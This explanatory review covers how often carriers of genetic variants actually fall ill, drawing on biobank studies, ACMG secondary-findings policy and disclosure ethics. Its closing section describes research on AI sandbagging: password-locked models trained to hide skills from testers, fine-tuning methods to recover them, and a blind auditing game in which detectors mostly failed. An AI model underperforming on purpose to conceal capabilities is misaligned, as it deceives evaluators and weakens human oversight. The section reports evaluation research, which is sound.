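Because the UK Biobank did not recruit through cancer clinics, researchers can use it to estimate the risk for carriers whose families have no history of cancer. Jackson, Weedon and colleagues did this in *Influence of family history on penetrance of hereditary cancers* (2023), using the DNA sequences of 454,712 participants. They looked for harmful variants in *BRCA1* and *BRCA2*, which raise the risk of breast cancer, and in three genes behind Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of bowel and some other cancers.

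When they joined, participants reported whether a parent, brother or sister had had breast or bowel cancer. The researchers took participants' own diagnoses from national cancer registries. They estimated the risk up to age 60 with a statistical model that accounted for screening, preventive breast removal and deaths.

| Gene | Carriers | Cancer | Risk to age 60 with an affected close relative | Risk to age 60 without one |
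|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BRCA1* | 230 women | Breast | 44.7% (32.2–59.3%) | 22.8% (15.9–32.0%) |
| *BRCA2* | 611 women | Breast | 24.1% (17.5–32.6%) | 17.9% (13.8–23.0%) |
| *MLH1* | 89 people | Bowel | 30.9% (18.1–49.3%) | 20.5% (9.6–40.5%) |
| *MSH2* | 71 people | Bowel | 38.3% (21.5–61.8%) | 8.3% (2.1–30.4%) |
| *MSH6* | 421 people | Bowel | 6.5% (2.7–15.1%) | 8.3% (5.1–13.2%) |

Only the difference for *BRCA1* was statistically significant in this model. When the researchers pooled all five genes, carriers with an affected close relative were 1.76 times as likely to get cancer before 60 as carriers without one (margin of error 1.40 to 2.20). Families with an affected relative may share other causes of cancer besides the variant. Scores that add up many common variants did not account for the difference, so those other causes remain unknown. The true difference may be larger, because the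 researchers counted a woman whose aunt and grandmother had breast cancer as having no family history.

Manchanda, Evans and colleagues (2024) sharply criticized the UK Biobank analysis in *Penetrance estimates of hereditary cancers in a population setting*. The Biobank recruited people aged 40 to 69, but the analysis counted their years at risk from birth. This creates survival bias, because a carrier who died of breast cancer at 35 could not have joined, and the sample is therefore missing some of the people who fell ill youngest. The volunteers were also unusually healthy. At ages 70 to 74, their death rate was 46% to 56% lower than the general population's, and their cancer rate was 12% to 18% lower. Both biases lower the measured penetrance.

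The critics also objected to a chart that showed the risk up to age 60 next to a 30% threshold for specialist care. That threshold, set by the British guidance body NICE, applies to lifetime risk. In the original analysis, *BRCA1* carriers without a family history developed breast cancer at 7.2 times the comparison rate. Manchanda and colleagues calculate that this would put their risk at about 60% by age 80, twice the threshold. This is consistent with the 22.8% risk by age 60, since many breast cancers appear later. But the calculation assumes that the variant multiplies risk equally at every age, an assumption they criticise in the original analysis.

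Jackson, Weedon and colleagues (2024), in *Response to Penetrance estimates of hereditary cancers in a population setting*, replied that the cancer registries go back to the early 1970s and include more than 5,600 participants who had breast cancer before they joined. This answers the concern about missing records, but the data still leave out women who died before they could join.

The original study had a better check for that problem. Breast cancer is rare in men, so it should remove very few male carriers from the sample. Harmful *BRCA* variants turned up in 0.38% of the men and 0.34% of the women, which suggests that about 11% of female carriers were missing, though the difference could be due to chance. In their reply, Jackson and colleagues argue that adding these women would not change the results much. They also report a direct count of carriers already past 60, in which 33.9% of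 those with a *BRCA1* variant and 24.4% of those with a *BRCA2* variant had developed cancer by that age. If 11% of carriers were missing and all of them had had cancer by 60, these figures would rise noticeably but not drastically, to about 41% and 33%.

Jackson and colleagues accept that their estimates are a lower bound, but they say that the larger studies their critics prefer recruited mainly through cancer genetics clinics, which biases the results upwards. An earlier Israeli study that they cite did not recruit through clinics, yet it estimated a much higher risk for *BRCA1* carriers, 60% by age 60 and 83% by age 80. But that study covered only three variants common among Ashkenazi Jews and counted ovarian as well as breast cancer, so its figures are not directly comparable with those from the UK Biobank.

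Jackson and colleagues wanted to help people who learn of a variant by chance. Their example is a healthy mother who has her genome sequenced to help diagnose her child's severe developmental delay and turns out to have a harmful *BRCA1* variant. Figures from cancer clinics probably overstate her risk, while those from the UK Biobank probably understate it. Even on the lower figures, her risk is much higher than other women's, so she still has good reason to see a specialist. But her decision about preventive surgery could depend on which figures her doctor uses.

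*Estimating cancer risk in carriers of Lynch syndrome variants in UK Biobank* describes the same problem for Lynch syndrome. Most risk estimates come from people who were tested because they or a close relative had a related cancer. European guidelines recommend a colonoscopy every two years from age 25 for carriers of *MLH1* and *MSH2* variants, and from 35 for *MSH6*. The UK Biobank figures are too uncertain to justify changing this advice. For *MSH2* carriers without a family history, for example, the margin of error for the risk estimate runs from 2.1% to 30.4%.

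### An average of 6.9%

Low penetrance in biobanks extends beyond a few genes. Ciesielski and colleagues discuss an analysis of more than 5,000 variants that were listed as harmful in databases or expected to disable a gene. The variants' mean penetrance was 6.9% (margin of error 6.0% to 7.8%) across the UK Biobank and BioMe, a biobank in New York. *Deleterious Variants Contribute Minimal Excess Risk in Large-Scale Testing* reports a similar pattern among 486,956 people in Taiwan.

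Ciesielski and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that families and patients in clinical studies tend to share other causes of the disease, which are less common in a mixed population. The second is the "winner's curse". When researchers run many small studies of an effect, those that overestimate it by chance are the most likely to lead to a reported discovery, and larger studies later find a weaker effect.

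The 6.9% average is a poor guide to any one variant, because the estimates vary widely. For *BRCA1* the mean was 38%, but estimates for individual variants ranged from 0% to 100%. Rare variants easily produce such extremes, because if only one person in a biobank has a variant, its measured penetrance must be either 0% or 100%. The accuracy of the average also depends on whether databases correctly classify variants as harmful and whether laboratories correctly identify who has them.

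### Healthy people who only appear to be carriers

Laboratories sometimes report a variant that a person does not have. The most common harmful variant in *HNF1A* is an extra letter C in a long run of Cs, which sequencing machines easily misread. Mirshahi and colleagues found it in 29 of Geisinger's samples, but when they retested those samples with an older, more reliable method, only 4 had it. The 25 false carriers would have outnumbered the 14 real ones in the analysis and made the penetrance look much lower. They could not retest the UK Biobank's samples, so they excluded this variant from the UK Biobank analysis.

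Genotyping chips, which test for a fixed list of variants instead of reading the whole sequence, are less reliable for rare variants. In *Assessing the Pathogenicity, Penetrance, and Expressivity of Putative Disease-Causing Variants*, Wright, West and colleagues (2019) checked 4,585 rare and potentially harmful variants on the UK Biobank's chip. They judged the results good enough to use for only 1,244 (27%).

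A correctly read variant may also be less harmful than it looks. Gudmundsson, Singer-Berk and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring penetrance of clinically relevant variants in over 800,000 humans*, used gnomAD, a database that pools DNA sequences from many studies. They chose 77 genes in which losing one working copy causes a severe disease before the age of three. In the complete genomes of 76,215 people, they found 734 variants that software predicted would disable one of these genes. The database has no systematic health records, but people with such severe diseases would rarely have joined the studies behind it. The researchers therefore presumed the carriers were healthy and investigated each variant to find out why.

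They report an explanation for 701 of the 734 variants, or 95%. Many were annotation errors, in which software had wrongly predicted the variant's effect. Some variants were near the end of the gene, where the cell may still make most of the protein, and others were in parts of the gene that cells seldom use.

In other cases the person had not inherited the variant. Blood stem cells acquire new variants during life, and a cell with one can multiply until its descendants make up a large part of the blood. The person is then a mosaic, with the variant in only some cells. Because the tested DNA came from blood, such a variant can look inherited. An inherited variant normally appears in about half of the sequence readings at that point in the gene, so the researchers suspected mosaicism when the share was below 25%. Slightly higher shares were also suspicious, and people with those results tended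 to be older.

Sometimes a second variant cancels the effect of the first. If one variant deletes a letter and shifts how the cell reads the rest of the gene, another nearby can shift it back. One variant in *GJB2* causes a skin and hearing disease that kills in childhood, yet in a separate search, Gudmundsson and colleagues found 35 people in the database who had it. All 35 also had a second variant that stops production of the protein early. In the one person whose raw data the researchers could examine, both variants were on the same copy of the gene. The second variant prevents that copy from making the harmful protein, and the other copy still works. Thirty-four of the 35 people had East Asian ancestry, so they probably inherited the pair from a common ancestor.

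The 95% figure is generous because it includes 86 variants that the researchers rated uncertain due to missing data or conflicting evidence. Without these, the total is 615, or 84%. Some of the remaining explanations are also only suspected. For example, the researchers excluded people from the 1000 Genomes Project because its DNA comes from cells grown in a laboratory, which can acquire variants that the person did not have. A variant near the end of a gene can also still cause disease if the shortened protein is harmful.

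The result also applies to an unusual set of genes, because Gudmundsson and colleagues selected diseases that strike early and affect nearly every carrier. A healthy adult who appeared to carry one of these variants was therefore reason to suspect an error. Healthy carriers of *BRCA1* or *HNF1A* variants are much less surprising. In the diabetes study, a second test confirmed all of the other 64 samples from Geisinger, so false positives cannot explain the low penetrance there. Still, a healthy person who appears to carry a variant for a severe childhood disease should have the result checked before anyone treats it as a case of reduced penetrance. The *GJB2* carriers are a real case of reduced penetrance, because they have the variant and a modifier protects them.

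### A score in place of "ill" or "well"

As with *KCNQ4* and hearing loss, penetrance also depends on the threshold doctors use to define a disease. *Investigating the sources of variable impact of pathogenic variants* examined 205 people with variants that raise triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. Carriers counted as affected only if they had more than 200 milligrams per decilitre. By that definition, 115 were affected, a penetrance of 56%.

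In *Machine learning-based penetrance of genetic variants*, Forrest, Vy and colleagues (2025) replaced the yes-or-no diagnosis with a score. They trained computer models for 10 diseases on the health records of 1,347,298 people. Each model uses routine blood tests, measurements such as blood pressure, and details such as age to estimate how likely a person is to have the disease, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then applied the models to people in BioMe for whom they also had genetic data. They gave a penetrance score to each of 1,648 rare variants in 31 genes by comparing the scores of carriers, adjusting for age, sex, body mass index and ancestry.

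*Phenotype first* (Halbritter and Olinger, 2026) describes how this worked for polycystic kidney disease, in which cysts gradually damage the kidneys. One variant of unknown significance in the gene *PKD2* scored 0.89, and both of its carriers had declining kidney function. Another scored 0.17, and its two carriers had no kidney disease. A conventional laboratory report would have labeled both variants "uncertain".

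These examples are less persuasive than they look. The kidney model relies most heavily on blood tests of kidney function, so carriers of a high-scoring variant will almost certainly have poor kidney function. The model was not given scans, which show the cysts themselves, or family history. Some of the patients in its training data may have had other kidney diseases, because the records used to identify cases included a general code for chronic kidney disease. Each of the two scores is also based on only two people.

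The score reflects how closely carriers' test results resemble those of patients, so it mixes the chance of having the disease with its severity. A score of 0.89 is therefore not a penetrance of 89% in the usual sense. A young carrier with normal blood tests might score low and still fall ill at 60. In an announcement by Mount Sinai (2025), the New York hospital group where the researchers work, Forrest suggests that doctors could one day use the scores to decide who needs earlier screening, for instance among people with Lynch syndrome variants. The team plans to study whether people with high-risk variants go on to develop disease.

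The scores also depend on which people the researchers count. Halbritter and Olinger report that, for variants found in both BioMe and the UK Biobank, the two sets of scores correlate only weakly. A doctor in London therefore can't safely assume that a score from New York applies to her patient.

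## Which uncertain genetic results are reported, and to whom

A laboratory that sequences a child's genome to explain a developmental delay can also search the same data for a harmful *BRCA1* variant. Geneticists call a result a secondary finding when the laboratory deliberately looks for it in genes unrelated to the reason for the test. Many people with such a finding have no symptoms and no affected relatives, and doctors must decide whether to tell them about a disease they may never develop.

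The most influential guidance is a list of genes from the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG). *Recommendations for reporting of secondary findings in clinical exome and genome sequencing* (Miller, Lee and colleagues, 2021) cites two large studies that searched these genes. One found a reportable result in about 2% of 49,960 UK Biobank participants, and the other in 2.54% of 21,915 people from a range of clinical settings.

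### From 56 genes to 84

The ACMG published its first recommendations in March 2013. Whenever a doctor ordered sequencing of a patient's genome or exome (the parts that code for proteins), the laboratory was to search a fixed set of genes and report any harmful variants to the doctor. According to *Secondary Findings from Exome Sequencing of a Greek Cohort*, the set contained 56 genes. The policy covered children as well as adults, and patients could avoid the search only by refusing sequencing. According to BioNews' *New genome sequencing recommendation enables patients to opt out*, the ACMG admitted that this might seem to violate a patient's "right not to know", but argued that the duty to prevent harm took priority. The ACMG also thought it impractical to counsel every patient in advance about dozens of unrelated diseases, as clinics do for the single disease Huntington's.

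Critics objected that some of the results might not predict disease. The ACMG (2013), in *Incidental Findings in Clinical Genomics*, replied that it would be unethical to withhold a result that conveyed "the near certainty" of a preventable illness. It agreed that laboratories should not report variants of low or unknown penetrance. But the ACMG's list of genes to report included *BRCA1*, and many women with a harmful variant in that gene never develop breast cancer.

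In November 2014 the ACMG announced that it had changed the policy to let patients opt out, citing a consensus among its members, and reported the results of a member survey (ACMG, 2014). Laboratories have applied the policy differently. In one study that Miller and colleagues cite, 4 of 12 laboratories searched the list only if the patient opted in.

The 2017 version added four genes and removed one, for a total of 59. The list grew to 73 genes in 2021, 78 in 2022 and 81 in 2023. The newest version found, *ACMG SF v3.3 list for reporting of secondary findings* (Lee, Abul-Husn and colleagues, 2025), adds three more, for a total of 84. Genes seldom come off the list. In 2013 the ACMG had called for a national registry to record what happened to people who received these results. Miller and colleagues acknowledge in their policy statement that there was still no such registry in 2021 and that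 experience with reporting had led to few removals.

Other countries are more cautious. *Reporting practices for secondary findings among ERN GENTURIS member institutions* reports that the European Society of Human Genetics and the Canadian College of Medical Genetics oppose routine searches for such findings and want testing to stay as close as possible to the patient's original problem. A French professional society and Genomics England, the British government's genomics company, support searching, and each has its own list.

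### How the ACMG chooses genes

*ACMG SF v3.0 list for reporting of secondary findings* (Miller, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes the criteria for the list. The working group considers how severe the disease is, how many carriers develop it, whether doctors can prevent or treat it, and how burdensome the treatment or monitoring would be. Standard sequencing must also detect most of the harmful variants. That requirement alone kept diseases caused by repeats of three DNA letters, such as Huntington's, off the 2021 list.

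There is no minimum penetrance. Gordon and colleagues argue that any cutoff would be arbitrary, because the evidence is incomplete and biased. They prefer estimates from the general population, since those best match a person with a secondary finding, but do not insist on them. They do require higher penetrance when a result would probably lead healthy people into risky or burdensome treatment. (The 2021 list nevertheless describes several genes as meeting a "penetrance threshold", without giving a number.)

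A simple inequality shows why the treatment matters. Let *p* be the penetrance, *B* the benefit of early treatment to a carrier who would have fallen ill, and *H* the harm of that treatment to one who would have stayed well. Reporting does more good than harm if:

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

If the harm is a tenth of the benefit, a penetrance above about 9% is enough to justify reporting, but if the two are equal, penetrance must exceed 50%. The working group debates each gene and votes instead of using a formula like this, and Gordon and colleagues defend that approach as more responsible than an algorithm.

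The working group's decisions on two diabetes genes show that high penetrance is neither necessary nor sufficient for a gene to be listed. Nearly everyone with a harmful *GCK* variant has raised blood sugar, but Lee and colleagues left the gene off the list because the condition is mild and needs no treatment. The people who nominated it hoped to spare carriers unnecessary diabetes drugs, especially in pregnancy, but the working group considered that outside the list's purpose. *HNF1A* has been on the list since 2021, despite its low penetrance in the UK Biobank, because early treatment may prevent complications.

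The working group postponed its vote on *ADA2* because penetrance data were missing. Two harmful copies of this gene can cause strokes, which drugs can prevent. Doctors would recommend lifelong treatment for everyone with such a result, including people who feel well, but nobody has measured how many people identified through sequencing rather than illness ever become ill. In 2021 the group had rejected three ovarian cancer genes, *BRIP1*, *RAD51C* and *RAD51D*, partly because their penetrance is lower and partly because screening works poorly and preventive treatment can cause harm.

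The group gave penetrance less weight for *FLNC* and *TTN*, two genes linked to heart-muscle disease, because the possible outcomes are so severe. Sudden cardiac death is often the first sign of *FLNC* disease. In 2021, the group rejected *TTR*, a gene linked to harmful protein deposits, partly because some carriers never fall ill. It accepted the gene a year later, and *ACMG SF v3.1 list for reporting of secondary findings* (2022) cites new population data and known inequities in research and care as factors in that decision.

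Carriers of listed variants can live to a very old age. Carlson, Wojczynski and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence of clinically actionable disease variants in exceptionally long-lived families*, found a harmful variant of the listed gene *SDHC* in a 99-year-old woman and two of her children. The tumours linked to this gene usually appear before age 45, but none of the three was known to have had one, and the mother later died of a cause other than cancer. One family cannot establish a variant's penetrance, but this one shows that a positive result can leave open whether a carrier will develop a tumour.

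### Two copies of C282Y

The gene *HFE* helps control how much iron the body absorbs from food. People who inherit its C282Y variant from both parents have hereditary haemochromatosis, which means they absorb too much iron, and the excess can damage the liver and other organs. The treatment is simple. A nurse regularly removes some of the patient's blood, which lowers the body's iron.

*HFE genotypes, haemochromatosis diagnosis and clinical outcomes at age 80 years* (Lucas, Atkins and colleagues, 2024) reports on 451,270 UK Biobank participants of European ancestry, followed for an average of 13.3 years. About 1 in 155 had two copies of C282Y (1,298 men and 1,604 women). The Biobank did not tell participants their genetic results, so the findings reflect ordinary medical care. The paper estimates the share of people who would have each outcome between ages 40 and 80, and compares people with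 two copies to people with neither C282Y nor H63D, another common *HFE* variant.

| Outcome by age 80 | Men, two copies | Men, neither variant | Women, two copies | Women, neither variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any liver disease | 20.3% | 8.3% | 8.9% | 6.8% |
| Liver fibrosis or cirrhosis | 7.7% | 1.3% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Liver cancer | 5.5% | 0.8% | No significant increase | |
| Joint replacement | 27.9% | 17.1% | 23.2% | 21.1% |
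| Death from any cause | 33.1% | 25.4% | No significant increase | |

By age 80, 56.4% of men and 40.5% of women with two copies of the variant had a diagnosis of haemochromatosis. These are the highest possible estimates of penetrance, but they overstate how many people the variant harms, because a doctor may make the diagnosis after a blood test shows high iron or a relative falls ill. The variant raised the risk of liver disease by 12 percentage points in men but only about two in women. It also added almost eight points to men's risk of dying by age 80. Most of this harm comes late in life, with 81.5% of deaths among men with two copies occurring after age 65.

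The true risk without treatment could be higher, because some of these people received treatment, the Biobank's volunteers were healthier than average, and the researchers relied mainly on hospital records, which miss milder illness. Earlier estimates varied widely. A Californian study of 152 people with two copies found almost no symptoms, whereas a Melbourne study found iron-related disease in 28.4% of men and 1.2% of women.

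The case for listing *HFE* rests largely on how easy the disease is to prevent. Grosse (2017), writing for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, applied a 12-point scale for the severity and likelihood of a disease and the safety and effectiveness of its treatment. Two copies of C282Y scored 10, even though the chance of a serious outcome on that scale was only 5% to 39%. Of the 59 entries then on the ACMG list, 20 scored 9 or less.

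The ACMG added the variant in 2021, but only for people with two copies. Miller and colleagues reasoned that doctors often miss the condition until it has damaged an organ, that treatment can prevent the damage, and that an inexpensive blood test, transferrin saturation, shows who needs treatment. In an American study that Lucas and colleagues cite, 144 of 201 people with two copies had no diagnosis, and 36% of those 144 already had too much iron. The other 64% had a reason, from the genetic result, to check their iron from time to time.

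Many people who would benefit from a report do not get one in time. Only 12.1% of the men and 3.4% of the women with two copies had a diagnosis when they joined the UK Biobank, at an average age of 57. Of the 31 men with two copies who later developed liver cancer, 17 had no diagnosis when they joined. Lucas and colleagues conclude that trials of screening are justified, but their study could not show how many cancers earlier diagnosis would have prevented.

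The ACMG's list of reportable results does not include the combination of one copy of C282Y and one of H63D. In the UK Biobank, men with this combination had no significant increase in liver disease or deaths, although 5.4% had a haemochromatosis diagnosis by age 80.

### What to call a low-penetrance variant

Laboratories usually sort variants into five classes, from benign to pathogenic, with "uncertain significance" in the middle. The classes mainly reflect how confident the laboratory is that a variant causes disease, so a "pathogenic" variant may make nearly every carrier ill or only a few. The ACMG tells laboratories to report only variants they class as pathogenic or likely pathogenic.

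The Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen) is an American project that evaluates genes and variants. Its working group's *Recommendations for risk allele evidence curation, classification, and reporting* (Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes low-penetrance variants and risk alleles from variants that cause highly penetrant disease. A laboratory can add "low penetrance" to "pathogenic" for a variant that causes a single-gene disease in relatively few carriers. A risk allele raises the chance of a disease but isn't enough to cause it, and the laboratory calls it established, likely or uncertain according to the evidence.

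Gordon and colleagues find lower-risk variants particularly difficult to handle when they occur in genes that also contain high-risk ones. The lower-risk variants count as pathogenic because they are linked to disease, but their risk may be too low to justify reporting them as secondary findings. If a laboratory reclassifies such a variant as a risk allele, the ACMG's reporting rule no longer covers it, although the carrier's risk has not changed.

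A result labeled low-penetrance can also be important. ClinGen's *Adult Summary Report* on *HFE* rates the actionability of having two copies of C282Y as "definitive", after experts raised the rating from "strong".

### Newborns and older children

Screening healthy babies can reveal how little doctors know about penetrance. Harmful variants in *ABCD1* can cause adrenoleukodystrophy, which in its severe form destroys brain tissue in boys. Researchers estimated its prevalence at about 1 in 14,000 before American states began screening newborns for it, and the estimate has since risen to 1 in 4,000. Lee and colleagues suggest that doctors may have missed many cases before screening, or that screening may now find babies who will never develop serious complications.

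The ACMG left *ABCD1* off its list in 2021 because newborn screening seemed the better way to find the disease it causes. It added the gene in 2025 because not every state screens for the disease and treatment works best before the brain disease has advanced. The working group decided against reporting a single harmful copy in girls and women because their main risk is a disorder of the spinal cord and nerves, and no treatment changes its course.

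England's Generation Study, run by Genomics England with the National Health Service, aims to sequence the genomes of 100,000 newborns and look for more than 200 rare conditions. Its penetrance criterion is that a high proportion of babies with the variant are expected to develop symptoms that seriously reduce their quality of life if undiagnosed. The study also requires strong evidence that the variant causes the condition, a clear benefit from treating children early, and treatment available to all families through the health service. These criteria exclude *BRCA1* and *HFE* because the diseases linked to them begin in adulthood, and treating a baby for them has no benefit.

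Geneticists have long advised against testing children for diseases that begin in adulthood, so that they can decide for themselves as adults. The ACMG accepts this principle for tests that families request, but in 2013 it made an exception for secondary findings. Its main argument was that a child with a harmful *BRCA1* variant very probably has a parent with the same variant. Reporting it could save the parent's life, which would also benefit the child. The ACMG added that a family with no known history of cancer might never think of testing the child later.

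Neither argument shows that the child personally needs the information at age five. If the family can be trusted to raise the matter later, the parents could get tested themselves and leave the child's result until adulthood. That is harder when only the child's genome is sequenced, because the laboratory can't warn the parents without revealing something about the child. In their policy statement, Miller and colleagues put the child's best interests first but acknowledge that the search may be the only chance to discover a serious risk in a parent. Canadian parents in one study they cite had mixed feelings about such results but felt obliged to learn them.

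### The right not to know and the claims of relatives

The right not to know is based on the idea that people should control what they learn about their own future. Some people would rather not know a result because it can cause anxiety or trouble with insurance. The case for this right is strongest when nothing can prevent the disease, as with Huntington's. It is weaker for *HFE*, because someone who doesn't know their result may develop preventable liver damage. An opt-out protects the right only if patients understand what they are refusing. They have to decide before anyone knows whether there is a result, because asking "do you want to hear about your *BRCA1* variant?" reveals that they have one.

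Disclosure to relatives is harder to decide because they share variants with the patient but have not agreed to any test. The English High Court considered a relative's claim in *ABC v St George's Healthcare NHS Trust* (2020). Doctors had diagnosed a man with Huntington's disease in 2009, while his daughter was pregnant. He refused to let them tell her, partly because he feared she would end the pregnancy. She learned of his diagnosis by accident after her child was born, and later tested positive herself. She sued, arguing that she would have had a test and an abortion if she had known.

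The judge ruled that the mental health trust, which had also provided the daughter with family therapy, owed her a legal duty to weigh her interest in knowing against her father's confidentiality. This duty did not automatically require the doctors to tell her. She lost the case because the judge found that responsible doctors could reasonably decide to respect the father's wishes, and was not persuaded that she would have ended the pregnancy. The ruling depended heavily on the trust's close relationship with her, and it does not settle what doctors owe to a cousin they have never met.

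### What disclosure does to people

Fear of psychological harm is a major reason for withholding uncertain results. The REVEAL trials tested for this harm using *APOE*, a gene whose ε4 variant raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Many people with ε4 never develop the disease, which also occurs in many people without the variant.

In *Disclosure of APOE Genotype for Risk of Alzheimer's Disease* (2009), Green, Roberts and colleagues randomly assigned 162 healthy adults who each had a parent with Alzheimer's either to learn their *APOE* result or to receive a risk estimate without it. Everyone received genetic counselling, and the researchers measured their mood six weeks, six months and a year later. Average anxiety scores were 4.5 in the group that learned the result and 4.4 in the other, depression scores were 8.8 and 8.7, and scores for distress about the test were 6.9 and 7.5. None of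 these differences was statistically significant.

Average scores could hide harm to the people who received bad news, so the researchers also examined those who learned they had ε4. Their anxiety and depression were no worse than in the group that was not told. They were more distressed about the test than people who learned they did not have ε4, which suggests that good news brought some relief.

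The trial is good evidence that well-prepared volunteers can cope with an uncertain result. Its participants had chosen to join a study of genetic risk, already knew that Alzheimer's ran in their family, and had passed a screening for serious psychological problems. The trial is weaker evidence for how people cope when they receive a secondary finding they hardly remember agreeing to, or when a relative gets an unexpected letter.

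Disclosure did change some people's insurance decisions. *Genetic Testing for Alzheimer's Disease and Its Impact on Insurance Purchasing Behavior* (Zick et al., 2005), an earlier REVEAL analysis of 148 participants, reported that almost 17% of those who learned they had ε4 changed their long-term care insurance within a year, compared with about 2% of those who learned they did not have it and 4% of those who were not told. US federal law bars health insurers from using genetic results to set premiums, but this protection does not cover long-term care insurance.

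## Models trained to hide a skill: does testing reveal a capability or create it?

A genetic test does not change a person's DNA, but tests of AI models often include fine-tuning, which changes the model. If a model fails a dangerous task and then succeeds after training on a few worked examples, the testers cannot tell from the score alone whether it already had the skill or learned it from the training. This matters because someone with little money or expertise may be able to bring out an existing skill, whereas teaching a new one usually takes far more of both.

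Researchers have found only a few models with a hidden skill, too few to study systematically, so they hide skills in models on purpose. Because they know which skill they hid, they can check which methods find it.

### Building a lock

The best-known way of hiding a skill comes from *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024), which distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to typical prompts for the task. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt, one that does not itself supply the skill, would produce good answers. Asking a model to translate French words like a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not. A capability is hidden from a tester who does not know a prompt that works.

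A password-locked model possesses a skill but exhibits it only when the prompt contains a password. Greenblatt and colleagues built theirs in four steps:

1. They trained a capable model to do the task as well as possible. For writing code, they used a version of Deepseek with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).
2. They trained a much weaker model, usually Pythia-1B, to attempt the same task. Its answers looked like real attempts but were often wrong.
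3. They collected answers from both models. They added the password to the problems that the strong model had answered and left it off those that the weak model had answered.
4. They trained a fresh copy of the capable model on the mixture, so that it imitated the strong model when it saw the password and the weak model when it did not.

In symbols, with *x* standing for a problem, the training data are:

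{(*x*, weak answer)} ∪ {(password + *x* + password, strong answer)}

The testers then try to recover the strong performance without the password, using the model's performance with the password as the benchmark.

### Opening it without the password

Greenblatt and colleagues password-locked models on four main tasks: writing code, solving competition mathematics problems, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and explaining what is wrong with faulty code. When the answers were long, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because one letter contains much less information than a full solution. Explaining faulty code was the only task on which the fine-tuned model remained well below its performance with the password.

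Training a model to recover some of its locked skills often restored the others too. Training on one branch of mathematics restored performance in the other branches, and this kind of transfer occurred even when the researchers had locked different subjects with different passwords. Training on a subject that wasn't locked restored much less.

Poor demonstrations worked less well, no matter how many the researchers used. When the examples came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked model overtook Llama-7B but often stayed far below its own best performance. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3, which tested for dangerous skills by training the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

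Testers may have no good demonstrations, especially if the model is more skilled than they are. If they can still recognise a good answer, they can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. In one version, the locked model attempted 640 problems, the researchers trained it on the 64 best attempts, and they repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden skill in coding and in explaining faulty code. It worked poorly in mathematics because the locked model, which was imitating Pythia-1B, gave very few correct answers to reward.

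*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared more techniques on password-locked models, including putting worked examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on correct answers, and "anti-refusal" training, which teaches a model to stop declining requests. Methods based on fine-tuning were generally the most effective, according to *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026).

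*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes a stronger password lock, which adds a second round of training called circuit breaking. This makes the model's internal activity, as well as its answers, differ when the password is missing. The paper also uses prefilling, in which the tester writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. Prefilling needs no demonstrations or training, but it only partly recovers the hidden skill.

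### A blind test

In all these experiments the testers knew that the model had a lock. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could find a lock without being told which models had one. A model sandbags when it performs below its real ability in a test. Researchers from the AI Security Institute and two other organisations split into two teams. The red team prepared two password-locked models, Cedar and Oak, and three harmless decoys. It gave some of the five odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion. The blue team had to work out which models were underperforming, and on which tasks.

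At first the blue team could not train the models. After 160 person-hours of reading answers, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, it had classified only one of the five correctly. It suspected all three decoys and missed Cedar, whose mistakes looked natural because the red team had trained it to imitate a real weaker model. One decoy was a small, unaltered model padded with inactive layers to look bigger, so the blue team expected more of it and found some of its ordinary failures suspicious.

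The team then had 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune. Training on a single correct demonstration per task raised Cedar's scores by roughly as much as the lock had lowered them, and the team now confidently identified it as locked. The team ran out of time to try this on the one task where Oak was underperforming, though later analysis showed that it would have worked. Anti-refusal training had no effect on either locked model. The team's final score was two correct out of five, still worse than guessing.

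The main difficulty was that training also improved the decoys. One gained 10 percentage points on hard science questions, so the blue team kept suspecting it. The gain was real, unlike a genetic test result that misreads a variant and makes a healthy person look like a carrier, but it did not mean that the model had been hiding anything. An unaltered model also gained 10 points on a reasoning test.

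Such a gain can be misleading. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), most of the models won nearly every game after training on one demonstration. Their opponent was a program that always responded the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves it had just seen. The training had taught it a winning sequence that might be useless against any other opponent.

Even with a locked model, the improvement from training may not match the ability that the lock was hiding. The password raised Oak's score on a hacking task by 13 points, but training on one demonstration raised it by about 36. Testers who attributed the whole increase to hidden ability would have estimated almost three times as much as the password revealed. The other 23 points or so may reflect new learning or a skill that the password did not fully bring out.

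Taylor and colleagues therefore separate removing sandbagging from detecting it. For the short term, they recommend fine-tuning a model on the test task to learn how dangerous it could be, and using the higher score whatever the reason for the increase. To show that the model had been underperforming, a developer would also have to rule out ordinary learning as the cause of the increase. The evidence for both uses comes from only ten models, five of them from a practice game, and one blue team.

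### Measuring how much training added

Bringing out an existing skill should take less information than teaching a new one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure that information in bits.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer. The lower the probability it gave the correct answer, the more information that answer carries. An answer with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of one half, 10 bits for about one in a thousand, and almost none for near-certainty.

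To calculate excess description length (EDL), researchers go through the training examples in order, recording the cost of each correct answer just before the model trains on it. They add up these costs. When training is over, they measure the average cost of an answer to new questions of the same kind, multiply it by the number of training examples, and subtract:

EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − *n* × L(θ\*)

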